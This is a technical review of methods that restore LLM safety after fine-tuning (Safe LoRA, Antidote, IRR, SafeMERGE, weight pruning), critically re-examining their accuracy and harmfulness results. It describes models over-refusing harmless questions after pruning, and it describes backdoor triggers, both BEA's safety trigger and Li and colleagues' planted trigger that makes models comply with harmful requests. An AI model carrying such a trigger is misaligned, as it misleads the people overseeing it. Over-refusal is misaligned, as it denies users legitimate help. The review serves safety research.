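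Results for the other models are more mixed. Gemma lost a fifth of its gain from fine-tuning, which the paper describes as sacrificing little utility, and still ended with a harmfulness score of 2.21. When Llama-3 was fine-tuned on harmless summaries alone, Safe LoRA lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.4 points, or 7% of the gain, and improved the harmfulness score by only 0.01, because ordinary fine-tuning had barely weakened the model's refusals.

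### The rival methods

The developers compared Safe LoRA mainly with two methods that add examples to the training data. SafeInstr adds harmful requests paired with safe answers. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) adds similar examples with a secret trigger phrase attached. The company running the model later includes the trigger in its prompts, which reactivates the safe behaviour.

On the summarization task, SafeInstr and BEA did about as well as the projection. With Llama-2, SafeInstr scored 50.21% on ROUGE-1 and 1.32 for harmfulness, while Safe LoRA scored 49.79% and 1.30. According to the paper's text, Safe LoRA's harmfulness score was at least 0.1 lower than those of both other methods, but in the paper's table it was only 0.02 lower than SafeInstr's. With Llama-3, SafeInstr had the lower harmfulness score, at 1.24 against 1.27, and nearly the same utility. BEA kept slightly more utility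 than Safe LoRA on both Llama models but was slightly less safe. The projection had a clear safety advantage only with Gemma, where it also reduced utility the most.

Safe LoRA did far better on Alpaca, where SafeInstr left the harmfulness score at 2.04 and BEA at 2.56. But the comparison put both rivals at a disadvantage, because the developers set the number of added safety examples in all experiments at 10% of the size of the harmful dataset, which comes to ten. That is 0.02% of Alpaca's 50,098 records, whereas the developers cite a finding that SafeInstr works with 3%. They acknowledge that both rivals need enough safety examples to be effective, and present this as a drawback. It is one, but the experiment doesn't show how SafeInstr and BEA would have done with an adequate number.

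An appendix adds a baseline using Vaccine, the method that hardens a model before fine-tuning. In one version of that test, the summarization score fell to 10.83%, far below the untouched model's 34%. In another, the MT-Bench score was 0.99, although the scale starts at 1. These results suggest that the baseline was trained or scored incorrectly, so they provide little evidence of how much Vaccine reduces capability when it works properly.

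### How many layers to project

The developers varied the threshold on Llama-2's summarization task and found that projecting more layers tended to lower ROUGE-1 further. They judged that projecting about 11% of the layers gave the best balance, with a loss of under two points. The same trade-off therefore exists within a single method, and the favourable result in the table comes from one setting chosen from several.

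That setting doesn't carry over easily. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the default threshold in Safe LoRA's released code as 0.5. It also reports that a threshold of 0.35, tested on two newer models, projected very few parts of the update and made almost no difference.

Users also can't always know in advance how many layers to project. In another appendix, the developers increased the share of harmful examples in the summarization data from 10% to 30% and 50%, and projected 7, 18 and 34 layers respectively. Harmfulness stayed between 1.2 and 1.3. A company that fine-tunes models for customers would have to choose the number without being told how much of the data was harmful. The developers report that projection changes updates learned from purely harmful data more than those learned from Alpaca or the mixed summaries, so a large change might be a warning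 of harmful data. But if the projection deletes most of an update, this measure mainly reflects how large the update was.

The appendix also contains a result that doesn't fit the finding that more projection means a greater loss of performance. When half the data was harmful and 34 of the 64 updates were projected, ROUGE-1 was 49.71%, higher than the 48.24% of ordinary LoRA. Either random variation hid the loss, or the model can learn to summarize these dialogues with less than half of its update intact. If the second explanation is right, the task is a poor test of plasticity.

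### How far to trust the summarization scores

Random variation is large enough to matter. The appendix repeats the experiment with 10% harmful data and reports 46.19% for ordinary LoRA on Llama-2, while the main results report 50.66% for what appears to be the same setting. The harmfulness scores also differ, at 1.53 and 2.63 respectively. The paper doesn't comment on the difference. The 4.5-point gap between the two baseline runs is about five times the 0.87 points that Safe LoRA appears to lose, and measured against the lower baseline, Safe LoRA would retain well over 100% of the gain.

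The small test set adds further uncertainty. If we assume that individual summary scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 200 summaries has a standard error of about one point, so half-point differences between methods mean very little. The results do support the weaker claim that Safe LoRA kept most of a gain of 16 to 20 points on the two Llama models.

Part of that gain probably comes from learning the length and style of the references, because chat models tend to write longer summaries than people do and the extra words lower their ROUGE-1 scores. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with Alpaca-style answers and dialogue summaries, using BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning more than by exact wording. Models scored about the same before and after fine-tuning. They concluded that these tasks were too insensitive to show how much utility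 a safety method preserves, and switched to instructions where a program can check whether the model complied.

The paper also never applies both of its utility tests to the same model. It reports MT-Bench scores only for the models trained on harmful examples or Alpaca, and ROUGE-1 scores only for those trained on summaries. Its results therefore don't show whether a model trained to summarize and then projected could still answer ordinary questions as well as before. The paper also doesn't test over-refusal or calibration.

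The largest omission from the original tests of Safe LoRA is a skill with right and wrong answers, such as maths. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose tasks of this kind when they retested the method in 2026.

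## What does Safe LoRA cost when fine-tuning aims at a measured skill?

In a 2026 study for Canada's National Research Council, Vishnubhotla and colleagues criticized earlier work on fine-tuning and safety for using "limited and seemingly random experimental settings". If researchers choose a LoRA rank and a number of training passes arbitrarily, the model may learn little, and its safety score then describes a model that nobody would want to use. The team therefore started with skills that have right and wrong answers, looked for the settings that taught each skill best, and measured safety alongside accuracy. Safe LoRA was the only safety method they tested.

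### The design

The team fine-tuned two Llama models, with one and eight billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with four and eight billion. Four of the five datasets have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, Science10k, ARC and BoolQ. Science10k has multiple-choice questions in advanced science, which the model answers with a short explanation followed by a letter. ARC has school science questions answered with a single letter, and BoolQ has questions answered with "true" or "false". The fifth dataset, Alpaca, has no checkable answers, so it is not in the Safe LoRA comparison.

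For each model and dataset, the researchers tried four LoRA settings, which varied the rank and the layers updated, and trained for five passes, giving them 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) to choose from. They measured safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from BeaverTails-Intent, 440 from SORRY-Bench and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

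Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the most accurate checkpoint to represent ordinary LoRA, because someone who fine-tunes without a safety method will normally keep that one. A Safe LoRA user might care more about accuracy or more about safety, so the researchers chose two Safe LoRA checkpoints, one with the highest accuracy and one with the lowest harmfulness rate. Comparing the most accurate checkpoint of each method is fair to both, because neither can look less accurate just from settings that suited the other.

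The study doesn't report the safest checkpoint of ordinary LoRA. Harmfulness varied between those checkpoints too, so a user willing to give up some accuracy might have found a safer model by choosing among them. The gap between ordinary LoRA and the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint therefore combines the effect of the method with the effect of picking the lowest of many harmfulness scores.

### What happened to accuracy

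The table shows 8 of the study's 16 combinations of model and task. All figures are percentages, and those in brackets are the share of the gain retained, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Harmfulness before | LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
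| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.94 | 68.46 | 49.73 (17) | 67.78 (97) | 5.11 | 6.93 | 2.50 | 3.18 |
| Llama-8B, ARC | 76.35 | 85.60 | 82.78 (70) | 85.60 (100) | 5.11 | 6.51 | 1.75 | 5.17 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.07 | 74.07 | 67.73 (76) | 69.93 (84) | 5.11 | 3.62 | 3.29 | 6.72 |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 26.13 | 55.40 | 46.33 (69) | 47.40 (73) | 9.39 | 10.76 | 5.98 | 8.27 |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.70 | 72.78 | 78.09 (135) | 79.08 (142) | 27.01 | 8.46 | 6.59 | 6.94 |
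| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.15 | 86.89 | 84.83 (76) | 85.86 (88) | 27.01 | 48.74 | 4.48 | 5.75 |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 44.43 | 76.80 | 70.96 (82) | 81.58 (115) | 6.80 | 7.03 | 5.11 | 5.86 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.73 | 77.73 | 67.80 (82) | 75.93 (97) | 6.80 | 5.71 | 6.57 | 9.74 |

Llama-8B's maths results depended heavily on the choice of checkpoint. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint kept 97% of the gain from fine-tuning and had less than half the harmfulness rate of ordinary LoRA. The safest checkpoint lowered the harmfulness rate by another 0.7 points, or about a dozen answers in 1,840, but it kept only 17% of the gain and was 18 points less accurate than the most accurate one.

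A sensible user would choose the more accurate of the two checkpoints, but finding it requires measuring accuracy and harmfulness across a range of settings. A paper that reported only one checkpoint would give a very different impression of the method depending on which it chose.

The safest checkpoint's accuracy is close to the original model's, which would make sense if the projection had deleted most of the update. But this checkpoint is also safer than the original model, at 2.5% against 5.1%, which deletion alone can't explain. What remained of the update may have strengthened the model's refusals, or the lowest of 20 noisy scores may have been partly luck.

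Choosing the checkpoint carefully didn't prevent Llama from losing accuracy on Science10k. Llama-1B lost nine points with the safest checkpoint and eight with the most accurate one, and even the smaller loss was more than a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. Llama-8B lost about six and four points, respectively.

By contrast, both Qwen-4B Safe LoRA checkpoints were at least five points more accurate on maths than ordinary LoRA, and both were safer. Qwen-8B's most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint also beat ordinary LoRA on maths by almost five points, with a slightly lower harmfulness rate.

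On Science10k, however, Qwen-8B's safest Safe LoRA checkpoint was ten points less accurate than the ordinary LoRA checkpoint and gave harmful answers slightly more often. It had the lowest harmfulness rate of the Safe LoRA checkpoints, so none of them was as safe as ordinary LoRA. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint had a harmfulness rate of 9.7%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary LoRA.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues summarize the Llama results by saying that Safe LoRA "improves safety but consistently lowers model capability", but their table has exceptions to both claims. On ARC, Llama-8B's most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint lost no accuracy compared with ordinary LoRA. On Science10k, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and also less safe, with a harmfulness rate of 6.7% against 3.6%. On BoolQ, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint was only very slightly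 less accurate, but its harmfulness rate was 10.0% against 7.8%.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning on Science10k had made both eight-billion-parameter models safer than they were originally. Safe LoRA had no lost safety to restore, and its similarity test can't distinguish an update that strengthens refusals from one that weakens them. But this can explain only some of the cases, because the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoints were also less safe than ordinary LoRA on BoolQ, where fine-tuning had made neither model safer.

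Across all 16 combinations, the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint scored below ordinary LoRA in 11, level with it in one and above it in four, all with Qwen models. The most accurate checkpoints retained a median of 97% of ordinary LoRA's gain. The safest checkpoints retained a median of 82%, with a range from 17% to 135%. Safe LoRA therefore often reduces the gain only slightly if the user selects for accuracy, but the loss varies too much to predict from a result on another model and task.

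### Do other studies find the same pattern?

*SafeMERGE* used Safe LoRA as a baseline on four models from the same two families, Llama and Qwen, and found the same split. Both Llama models were less accurate with Safe LoRA than with ordinary LoRA, whether fine-tuned on maths or biomedical questions, and kept 74% to 93% of ordinary LoRA's gain. Both Qwen models were more accurate with Safe LoRA on both tasks. For example, Qwen-2-7B scored 58.4% on maths before fine-tuning, 70.1% with ordinary LoRA and 74.4% with Safe LoRA.

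But Safe LoRA improved the Qwen models' safety less. On DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, it reduced the harmfulness rate of the maths-trained Qwen-2-7B only from 25.3% to 22.3%, whereas the rate for the maths-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 28.3% to 15.1%. The projection may have changed the Qwen models less, which would help explain why they lost no accuracy, but not why they improved. As with Gemma in the GuardSpace experiments, ordinary fine-tuning may have damaged some ability the models already had, and undoing part of the update may have restored it, but neither study tests this.

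Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured instruction following instead, and made 5% of the training data unsafe. With Safe LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B kept 78% of its gain but was no safer, with an attack success rate of 62.1% compared with 60.6% for ordinary LoRA. Gemma-3-4B kept 108% of its gain, and its attack success rate fell from 48.9% to 4.0%. These results come from single runs at the released code's default threshold, and attack success was judged by a text filter that looks for common refusal phrases.

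### How much of the gain is skill?

The scores before fine-tuning raise doubt about what the models learned. Llama-1B answered 19% of the ARC questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for these Llama models lists its score on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, as 59.4%. Llama-8B started at 46% on GSM8K in the Canadian study and at 74% in *SafeMERGE*. Its listed score is 84.5% with eight worked examples in the prompt.

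That last figure is higher than the 68.5% the model reached after fine-tuning. The tests use different prompts, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model that can solve over 80% of the problems in one setting didn't learn grade-school maths from this training. As with SST-2, much of the measured gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in response format may have led them to underestimate performance.

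This makes the share of gain retained harder to interpret. If the gain is mostly formatting, a checkpoint that keeps 97% of it may still have lost more than 3% of any new skill. The checkpoint that kept only 17% may still reason as well as the fine-tuned model but present its answers differently. One way to find out would be to give every checkpoint the same worked examples of the required format in the prompt and compare the scores again.

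Science10k is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because its training prompts tell the model exactly how to write the final line. But Qwen-8B scored only 23.7% before fine-tuning, about what it would get by guessing.

### When the answers make no sense

The answer format also affects the safety scores. Models trained on ARC's one-letter answers may reply to harmful prompts with a single letter, and BoolQ has a similar effect. In one of the study's examples, a user says they have murdered a friend and asks for a guide to destroying the evidence. Llama-8B, fine-tuned on BoolQ, replies "FALSE", which Llama Guard labels unsafe.

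The reply doesn't refuse, but it wouldn't help a murderer either. The original model's answer to the same prompt was arguably much worse, because it began by declining and then offered tips on cleaning the clothes. Llama Guard labelled both replies unsafe, so they count equally in the harmfulness rate.

The most impressive safety result in the table is for Qwen-4B fine-tuned on ARC, where Safe LoRA reduced the harmfulness rate from 48.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to 4.5%. Some of this improvement probably came from restoring the model's ability to answer in sentences, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that Safe LoRA reduced the loss of coherence on both ARC and BoolQ. In another of their examples, Llama-8B was trained on ARC and then given a prompt suggesting that women aren't clever enough for high-level jobs. Llama Guard labelled its reply unsafe after ordinary LoRA, but with Safe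 LoRA the model replied that it had no information to suggest that women can't do such jobs.

Safe LoRA has the real benefit of preserving the model's ability to respond in sentences, and a test of ARC accuracy would never show if that ability were lost. But this is a benefit to general ability and should not be counted as safety, as it is in the harmfulness rate.

To detect incoherent answers, the researchers computed perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For an answer of N tokens, the usual definition is

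perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i, given everything before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and a jumble of words has high perplexity. They recommend reporting it with every safety score. It is only a rough measure of coherence, as they say themselves, because a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the question can have low perplexity. They also suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, for instance as multiple-choice questions, which would show whether a model that only outputs letters still chooses the safe option.

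Another solution is to tell the judge how to label nonsense. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge models to count incoherent answers as safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one label for gibberish and another for gibberish with harmful elements. Separate labels are better for measuring how much capability a safety method removes. If nonsense counts as safe, a method could score well by destroying the model's ability to reply, and if it counts as unsafe, a method that only reduces nonsense can get credit for preventing harm.

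### Judges and benchmarks disagree

Judges can disagree about coherent answers too. Besides Llama Guard, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the judge released with SORRY-Bench, a small model trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers. It checks whether an answer complies with the request, while Llama Guard classifies the content as safe or unsafe. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can answer an alarming prompt without producing anything dangerous.

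The two judges agreed more closely on larger models. For Llama-1B, their scores often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth training passes, harmfulness as measured by Llama Guard fell, suggesting that the model had become safer, while compliance as measured by the SORRY-Bench judge rose, suggesting that it had become less safe.

Changing the prompts can also reverse a conclusion. With Llama Guard as the judge, Llama-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K was considerably safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on those from BeaverTails-Intent. The difference between Safe LoRA and ordinary LoRA may also depend on the benchmark, but readers can't check because the published comparison combines the four prompt sets.

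None of the four sets contains harmless prompts, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness rate may reward over-refusal.

Using several judges is a partial remedy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) labels an answer unsafe only if at least two of three safety judges do so. This reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but it can't correct an error that the judges share. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed could rise by as much as 0.24 after small changes, such as to the answers' style. Fine-tuning tends to change a model's style, so a judge that was accurate on the original model may be less accurate on the fine-tuned one.

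### Would a second run give the same result?

Each Safe LoRA result in the table comes from a single checkpoint. An earlier study from the same research council, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, suggests how much that matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run with five random seeds, then measured compliance with the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts.

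In the most extreme case, Llama-1B complied with either 73% or 82% of the harmful requests after four passes over Dolly, depending only on the seed. Repeated tests of one finished model also gave different results when its answers were generated with some randomness, as they are in normal use, and these results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama answered a racist request with a reprimand on one attempt and racist abuse on another.

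A nine-point difference would be larger than nearly all the safety differences between LoRA and Safe LoRA. The comparison is inexact, because a rate near 80% has more room to vary than one near 5%, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues used four times as many prompts. But many of their differences are only one or two points. For Llama-8B, the fall from 3.2% to 2.5% could easily disappear in a second run, while the accompanying 18-point loss in accuracy, which erased most of the model's maths gain, almost certainly would not.

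Fraser and colleagues also found that compliance rose or stayed high as training continued, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually fell after the first pass or two. These results came from different judges, so they may not conflict. For Llama-1B, the one model in both studies, compliance rose each time under the SORRY-Bench judge.

That judge also mislabels some empty answers as compliance. When asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, the Llama model trained on Dolly replied with a vague remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilling the request. Fraser and colleagues therefore also measured the toxicity of answers to hate-speech prompts, and found that some answers labelled as compliance were practically harmless.

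Small technical choices also affect measured safety. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate of the same automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as the chat template and numerical precision. Two papers may therefore report different safety gains for Safe LoRA largely because their software setups differ.

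Repeating every run takes a lot of compute, and Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh testing five models once each against testing one model five times. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose to test more models, which showed them how differently Llama and Qwen respond. Their comparison covers only one safety method, English prompts and models of at most eight billion parameters, and they present it as a demonstration of how much results vary. A customer deciding whether to use Safe LoRA on a particular model needs repeated runs on that model, with accuracy and harmfulness measured on the same checkpoints each time.

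## What else is lost when weights are pruned or merged after fine-tuning?

Safe LoRA edits the fine-tuning update one layer at a time. Other repairs set individual weights to zero, or blend the fine-tuned weights with those of a safer model. All of them rest on the assumption that what makes a model answer harmful requests can be removed without removing what it needs for its task. Researchers disagree about how far the two can be separated, and one widely cited pruning method does little to separate them.

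### How Antidote chooses what to delete

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) proposes deleting harmful weights after fine-tuning. The researchers had found that four earlier defences failed when the learning rate was high or the training was long, and a model may need both to learn its task. A repair made afterwards should work however the user trained the model.

The company running the fine-tuning service feeds the finished model harmful requests paired with harmful answers, 2,000 by default. It then scores every weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical strength of the input it receives:

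score = average over the texts of |w| × ‖X‖

Here w is the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall size of the inputs it multiplies in one text. Finally, the company sets the top-scoring share of the weights to zero. This needs no further training and takes a few minutes.

Antidote ranks weights by the Wanda score, which other researchers devised for making models smaller. That method deletes the weights with the lowest scores, because removing them barely affects the model. Antidote instead deletes the weights with the highest scores on harmful text. But the score reflects only how much signal passes through a weight, so a weight that helps the model form English sentences will also score highly on harmful text.

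Take an invented layer with four weights:

| Weight | Value | Input, harmful text | Score, harmful text | Input, ordinary text | Score, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | −0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If Antidote deletes one weight in four, it deletes A, which also matters most for ordinary text, and keeps B, which matters a lot for harmful text and hardly at all for anything else. Antidote scores the weights only on harmful text. A more careful rule would also score them on ordinary text, protect A and C, and delete B instead.

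The paper's tests suggest that many of the deleted weights are not specific to harmful behavior. When Huang and colleagues chose the weights with harmless data, the harmfulness rate averaged 68.5%, compared with 67.4% when they used harmful data. Without pruning, it averaged about 79% in the main experiment, which had the same proportions of harmful training data. Ranking the weights by size alone, with no data, gave 72.1%, and using a thousand harmful examples lowered that only to 69.3%. They conclude that the harmful examples are necessary, but by these figures most of the benefit comes from deleting large, heavily used weights of any kind.

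### What the deletions cost

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on another 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. All figures are percentages, and the AlpacaEval task score is the share of comparisons won.

| Task | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, Antidote | Harmfulness rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmfulness rate, Antidote |
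|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 79.4 | 64.6 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K | 21.9 | 16.1 | 77.8 | 65.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.3 | 41.8 | 73.8 | 60.5 |

The abstract describes this as "maintaining accuracy on downstream tasks", which is fair for SST-2 but not for maths. The paper doesn't give a GSM8K score before fine-tuning, but the score was 4.3% in a run with a learning rate so low that the model barely changed. Relative to that score, Antidote kept about 67% of the gain from fine-tuning. In another experiment that varied the length of training, it kept 61% on average and less than half after 40 passes. The 1.4-point loss on AlpacaEval is too small to interpret, since it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 122 questions.

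The paper's text also understates the loss. It reports that Antidote lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 0.38 points across five learning rates, but the averages in its table fall from 17.3% to 13.9%, a difference of 3.5 points.

For GSM8K, Huang and colleagues deleted only 5% of the weights. They give 20% as the default for other tasks, although the SST-2 results above match those they list for 10%. Deleting more weights on SST-2 had this effect:

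| Share of weights deleted | None | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 80.1 |
| Harmfulness rate (%) | 79.4 | 73.6 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 57.0 |

Pruning up to 15% of the weights looks worthwhile, since it lowers harmfulness by 20 points and accuracy by four. Going from 15% to 25% lowers accuracy by another 11 points and harmfulness by only two. But the accuracy figures are for classifying film reviews by sentiment, which a model can still do correctly after losing many other abilities.

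For ordinary customers, whose fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful, pruning can lower accuracy without making the model safer. After fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, Antidote lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 93.6% and left the harmfulness rate about the same (52.9% compared with 52.3%). The model had been about as unsafe before fine-tuning, so there was no damage for pruning to repair.

Huang and colleagues tested each model only on the task it had been fine-tuned for. Because their method deletes up to a fifth of the most heavily used weights, tests of the model's other abilities would be most useful.

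### Undoing changes instead of deleting weights

Antidote sets a weight to zero, which may be far from any value it had during training. IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), the method in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), instead returns the weight to its value in the aligned model. Even if IRR picks the wrong weights, it only removes what fine-tuning added.

IRR undoes a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must have the opposite sign to a "safety vector", the difference between the aligned model and a copy deliberately trained on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The weight must also be important for refusing, which the researchers measure with the Fisher score, the average of

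(∂ log p(refusal) ÷ ∂w)²

over a set of harmful requests. A high value means that a small change in the weight w would alter the probability of a refusal considerably. After undoing the selected changes, IRR slightly adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the lost task performance.

Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths, code or Chinese. IRR then lowered GSM8K accuracy from 43.1% to 42.9%, left the code score at 19.0%, and raised the Chinese score from 36.9% to 37.1%. It cut the average harmfulness rate on direct requests from 19.9% to 0.4% for the maths model, from 30.0% to 1.0% for the code model, and from 10.0% to 1.2% for the Chinese model. The main results omit the scores before fine-tuning. If the original model would have scored about 23% on GSM8K, as it did in *SafeMERGE*, IRR kept 99% of the gain from maths fine-tuning.

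Choosing the right changes to undo mattered here, unlike in Antidote. When Wu and colleagues undid randomly chosen changes, or ignored the sign condition, the model lost far more task performance at the same level of safety. Leaving out the final adjustment did less harm.

The IRR paper's results for a rival method, RESTA, show how misleading a test on one task can be. RESTA, which adds a safety vector to every weight, lowered the maths score by only about one point but the code score by four points out of 19. A maths test alone would have made the loss look small. The evaluation of IRR has a similar gap, because the main results don't include a coding test for the maths model or a maths test for the code model. They also don't include harmless requests that sound harmful, although the paper cites earlier work on repairs that make models too cautious.

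### Blending in a safer model

*SafeMERGE* keeps part of every change it distrusts. It uses Safe LoRA's similarity test to find suspicious layers, then mixes the task update in those layers with the update from a separate safety-trained model:

merged update = α × task update + (1 − α) × safety update

A typical α is 0.7 or 0.8, so the task update still dominates. For Llama-2 the method blended 28 of the 64 LoRA updates.

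This simple average worked well. The table compares it with TIES, another merging rule, designed to resolve conflicts between updates before combining them. The figures are GSM8K accuracies in per cent, with the share of the gain retained in brackets.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Simple average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 (91) | 26.5 (81) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 (106) | 74.2 (9) |
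| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 (124) | 60.7 (20) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 (106) | 56.7 (9) |

On biomedical questions, the simple average kept at least 98% of the gain from fine-tuning, while TIES kept no more than about a third. On the three telecom datasets, where the models learned much more from fine-tuning, the simple average kept at least 96% of the gain.

A merge can also leave a model worse than it was before fine-tuning. When the developers chose layers by how far they had moved, rather than by direction, GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1% for Llama-3.1, more than 30 points below the original model, and to 45.3% for Qwen-2. They explain that choosing by distance misidentifies useful changes as harmful, but losing useful changes alone should have returned the models to about their original scores. Perhaps the blended layers no longer worked together, or the safety-trained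 model was itself bad at maths. The paper doesn't report that model's maths score.

Of the three repair methods, *SafeMERGE* has the best evidence on general ability. The merged models scored within half a point of the originals on IFEval and MMLU, as did nearly all the models after ordinary fine-tuning. Apart from Llama-2's MMLU scores, which were at chance, these results are good evidence that the simple average did no broad damage.

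SafeMERGE does not address over-refusal, which is of some concern because its developers trained several safety models on different amounts of data and kept the one with the lowest harmfulness rate. That choice may favour a model that refuses too much, and merging would then pass that tendency to the customer's model. None of the three repair papers reports a calibration test in its main results.

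### Can harmful and useful weights be separated?

If a model produces harmful answers with a small set of weights that it rarely needs for anything else, pruning should reduce harmfulness steeply before it damages other abilities. If harmful and useful answers depend on the same weights, both should decline together as pruning removes more weights.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) made an early case for separating safety from usefulness. One of its methods scores parts of the model on safety data and on ordinary tasks, then selects those that rank high for safety but not for usefulness. Antidote lacks this protective step. By this measure, less than 3% of the weights were critical for safety. But a model needs these weights to refuse, so deleting them makes it less safe. Their small number doesn't prove that the weights behind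 harmful answers are also few.

Ponkshe and colleagues reached the opposite view by comparing whole updates. Besides deleting directions, they compared the main directions of harmful and useful fine-tuning and found a strong overlap. They interpret the shared directions as a general learning subspace, which a model uses for whatever it is taught. If so, pruning or projecting away harm should reduce useful learning roughly in proportion.

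The strongest evidence for separation is newer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score each weight w by

w × (∂L ÷ ∂w)

where L is the loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model finds that answer probable. A negative score means that deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. The Wanda score has no such sign. They also exclude every weight that ranks high for ordinary instructions, then delete what is left. In Llama-3.1-8B and two larger Qwen models, deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights was enough to reduce harmful answers sharply, even under attacks designed to bypass refusal. That is about one ten-thousandth of the share that Antidote deletes. Deleting equally many random weights of similar size did almost nothing.

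These findings can both be true. A direction in Ponkshe and colleagues' analysis combines changes to many weights, so directions could overlap heavily even if a tiny share of the individual weights specialized in harmful answers. Antidote can't benefit from such specialization, since it neither checks the sign nor protects useful weights. Its GSM8K losses are therefore about what one would expect if harm and usefulness were entangled, whether or not they are in the model.

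Even the more precise deletion had side effects. Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following, a far wider set of benchmarks than the repair papers use. Most scores held up, and instruction following dropped the most. The researchers also found that the pruned models had become more cautious and tended to refuse harmless questions, such as those about financial advice. The models often refused to say whether a request was harmful or explain why, although they could still do both when given the opening words of an answer. A company that uses a model to moderate content would quickly notice this loss, but MMLU does not test for it.

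The claim that abilities are "largely preserved" also calls for caution because of the way Orgad and colleagues chose the amount to prune. They looked for the best general-knowledge score at a low level of harm, and where they couldn't reach that level, they accepted up to a 10% fall in the knowledge score. This is reasonable for their aim of showing that separation is possible, and they don't offer the method as a finished defence.

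They also pruned models before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the pruned Llama scored 0.04 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for the unpruned one. For the largest Qwen, the improvement was smaller, from 0.22 to 0.15. They give no figures for how well the pruned models learned from Dolly.

### What happened when others tried Antidote

Orgad and colleagues found separation mainly in models with safety training, and little in base models. Pruning should therefore be riskier on a base model, and a retest by Li and colleagues partly fits that prediction. In their 2026 survey, they gave five small Llama and Qwen models a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and then applied Antidote.

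Antidote clearly helped only one of the models, the safety-trained Llama-3B, which complied with 44% of triggered requests instead of 84%. The base version of the same model got much worse, with compliance rising from 64% to 98% with the trigger and from 4% to 88% without it. Antidote did nothing useful for the safety-trained Qwen-4B. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences mean little.

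Li and colleagues say that the base Llama's functionality collapsed, but their evidence, a rise in compliance with harmful requests, shows only that refusal collapsed. The model complied with 88% of requests, so it could evidently still respond, and they did not test its other abilities.

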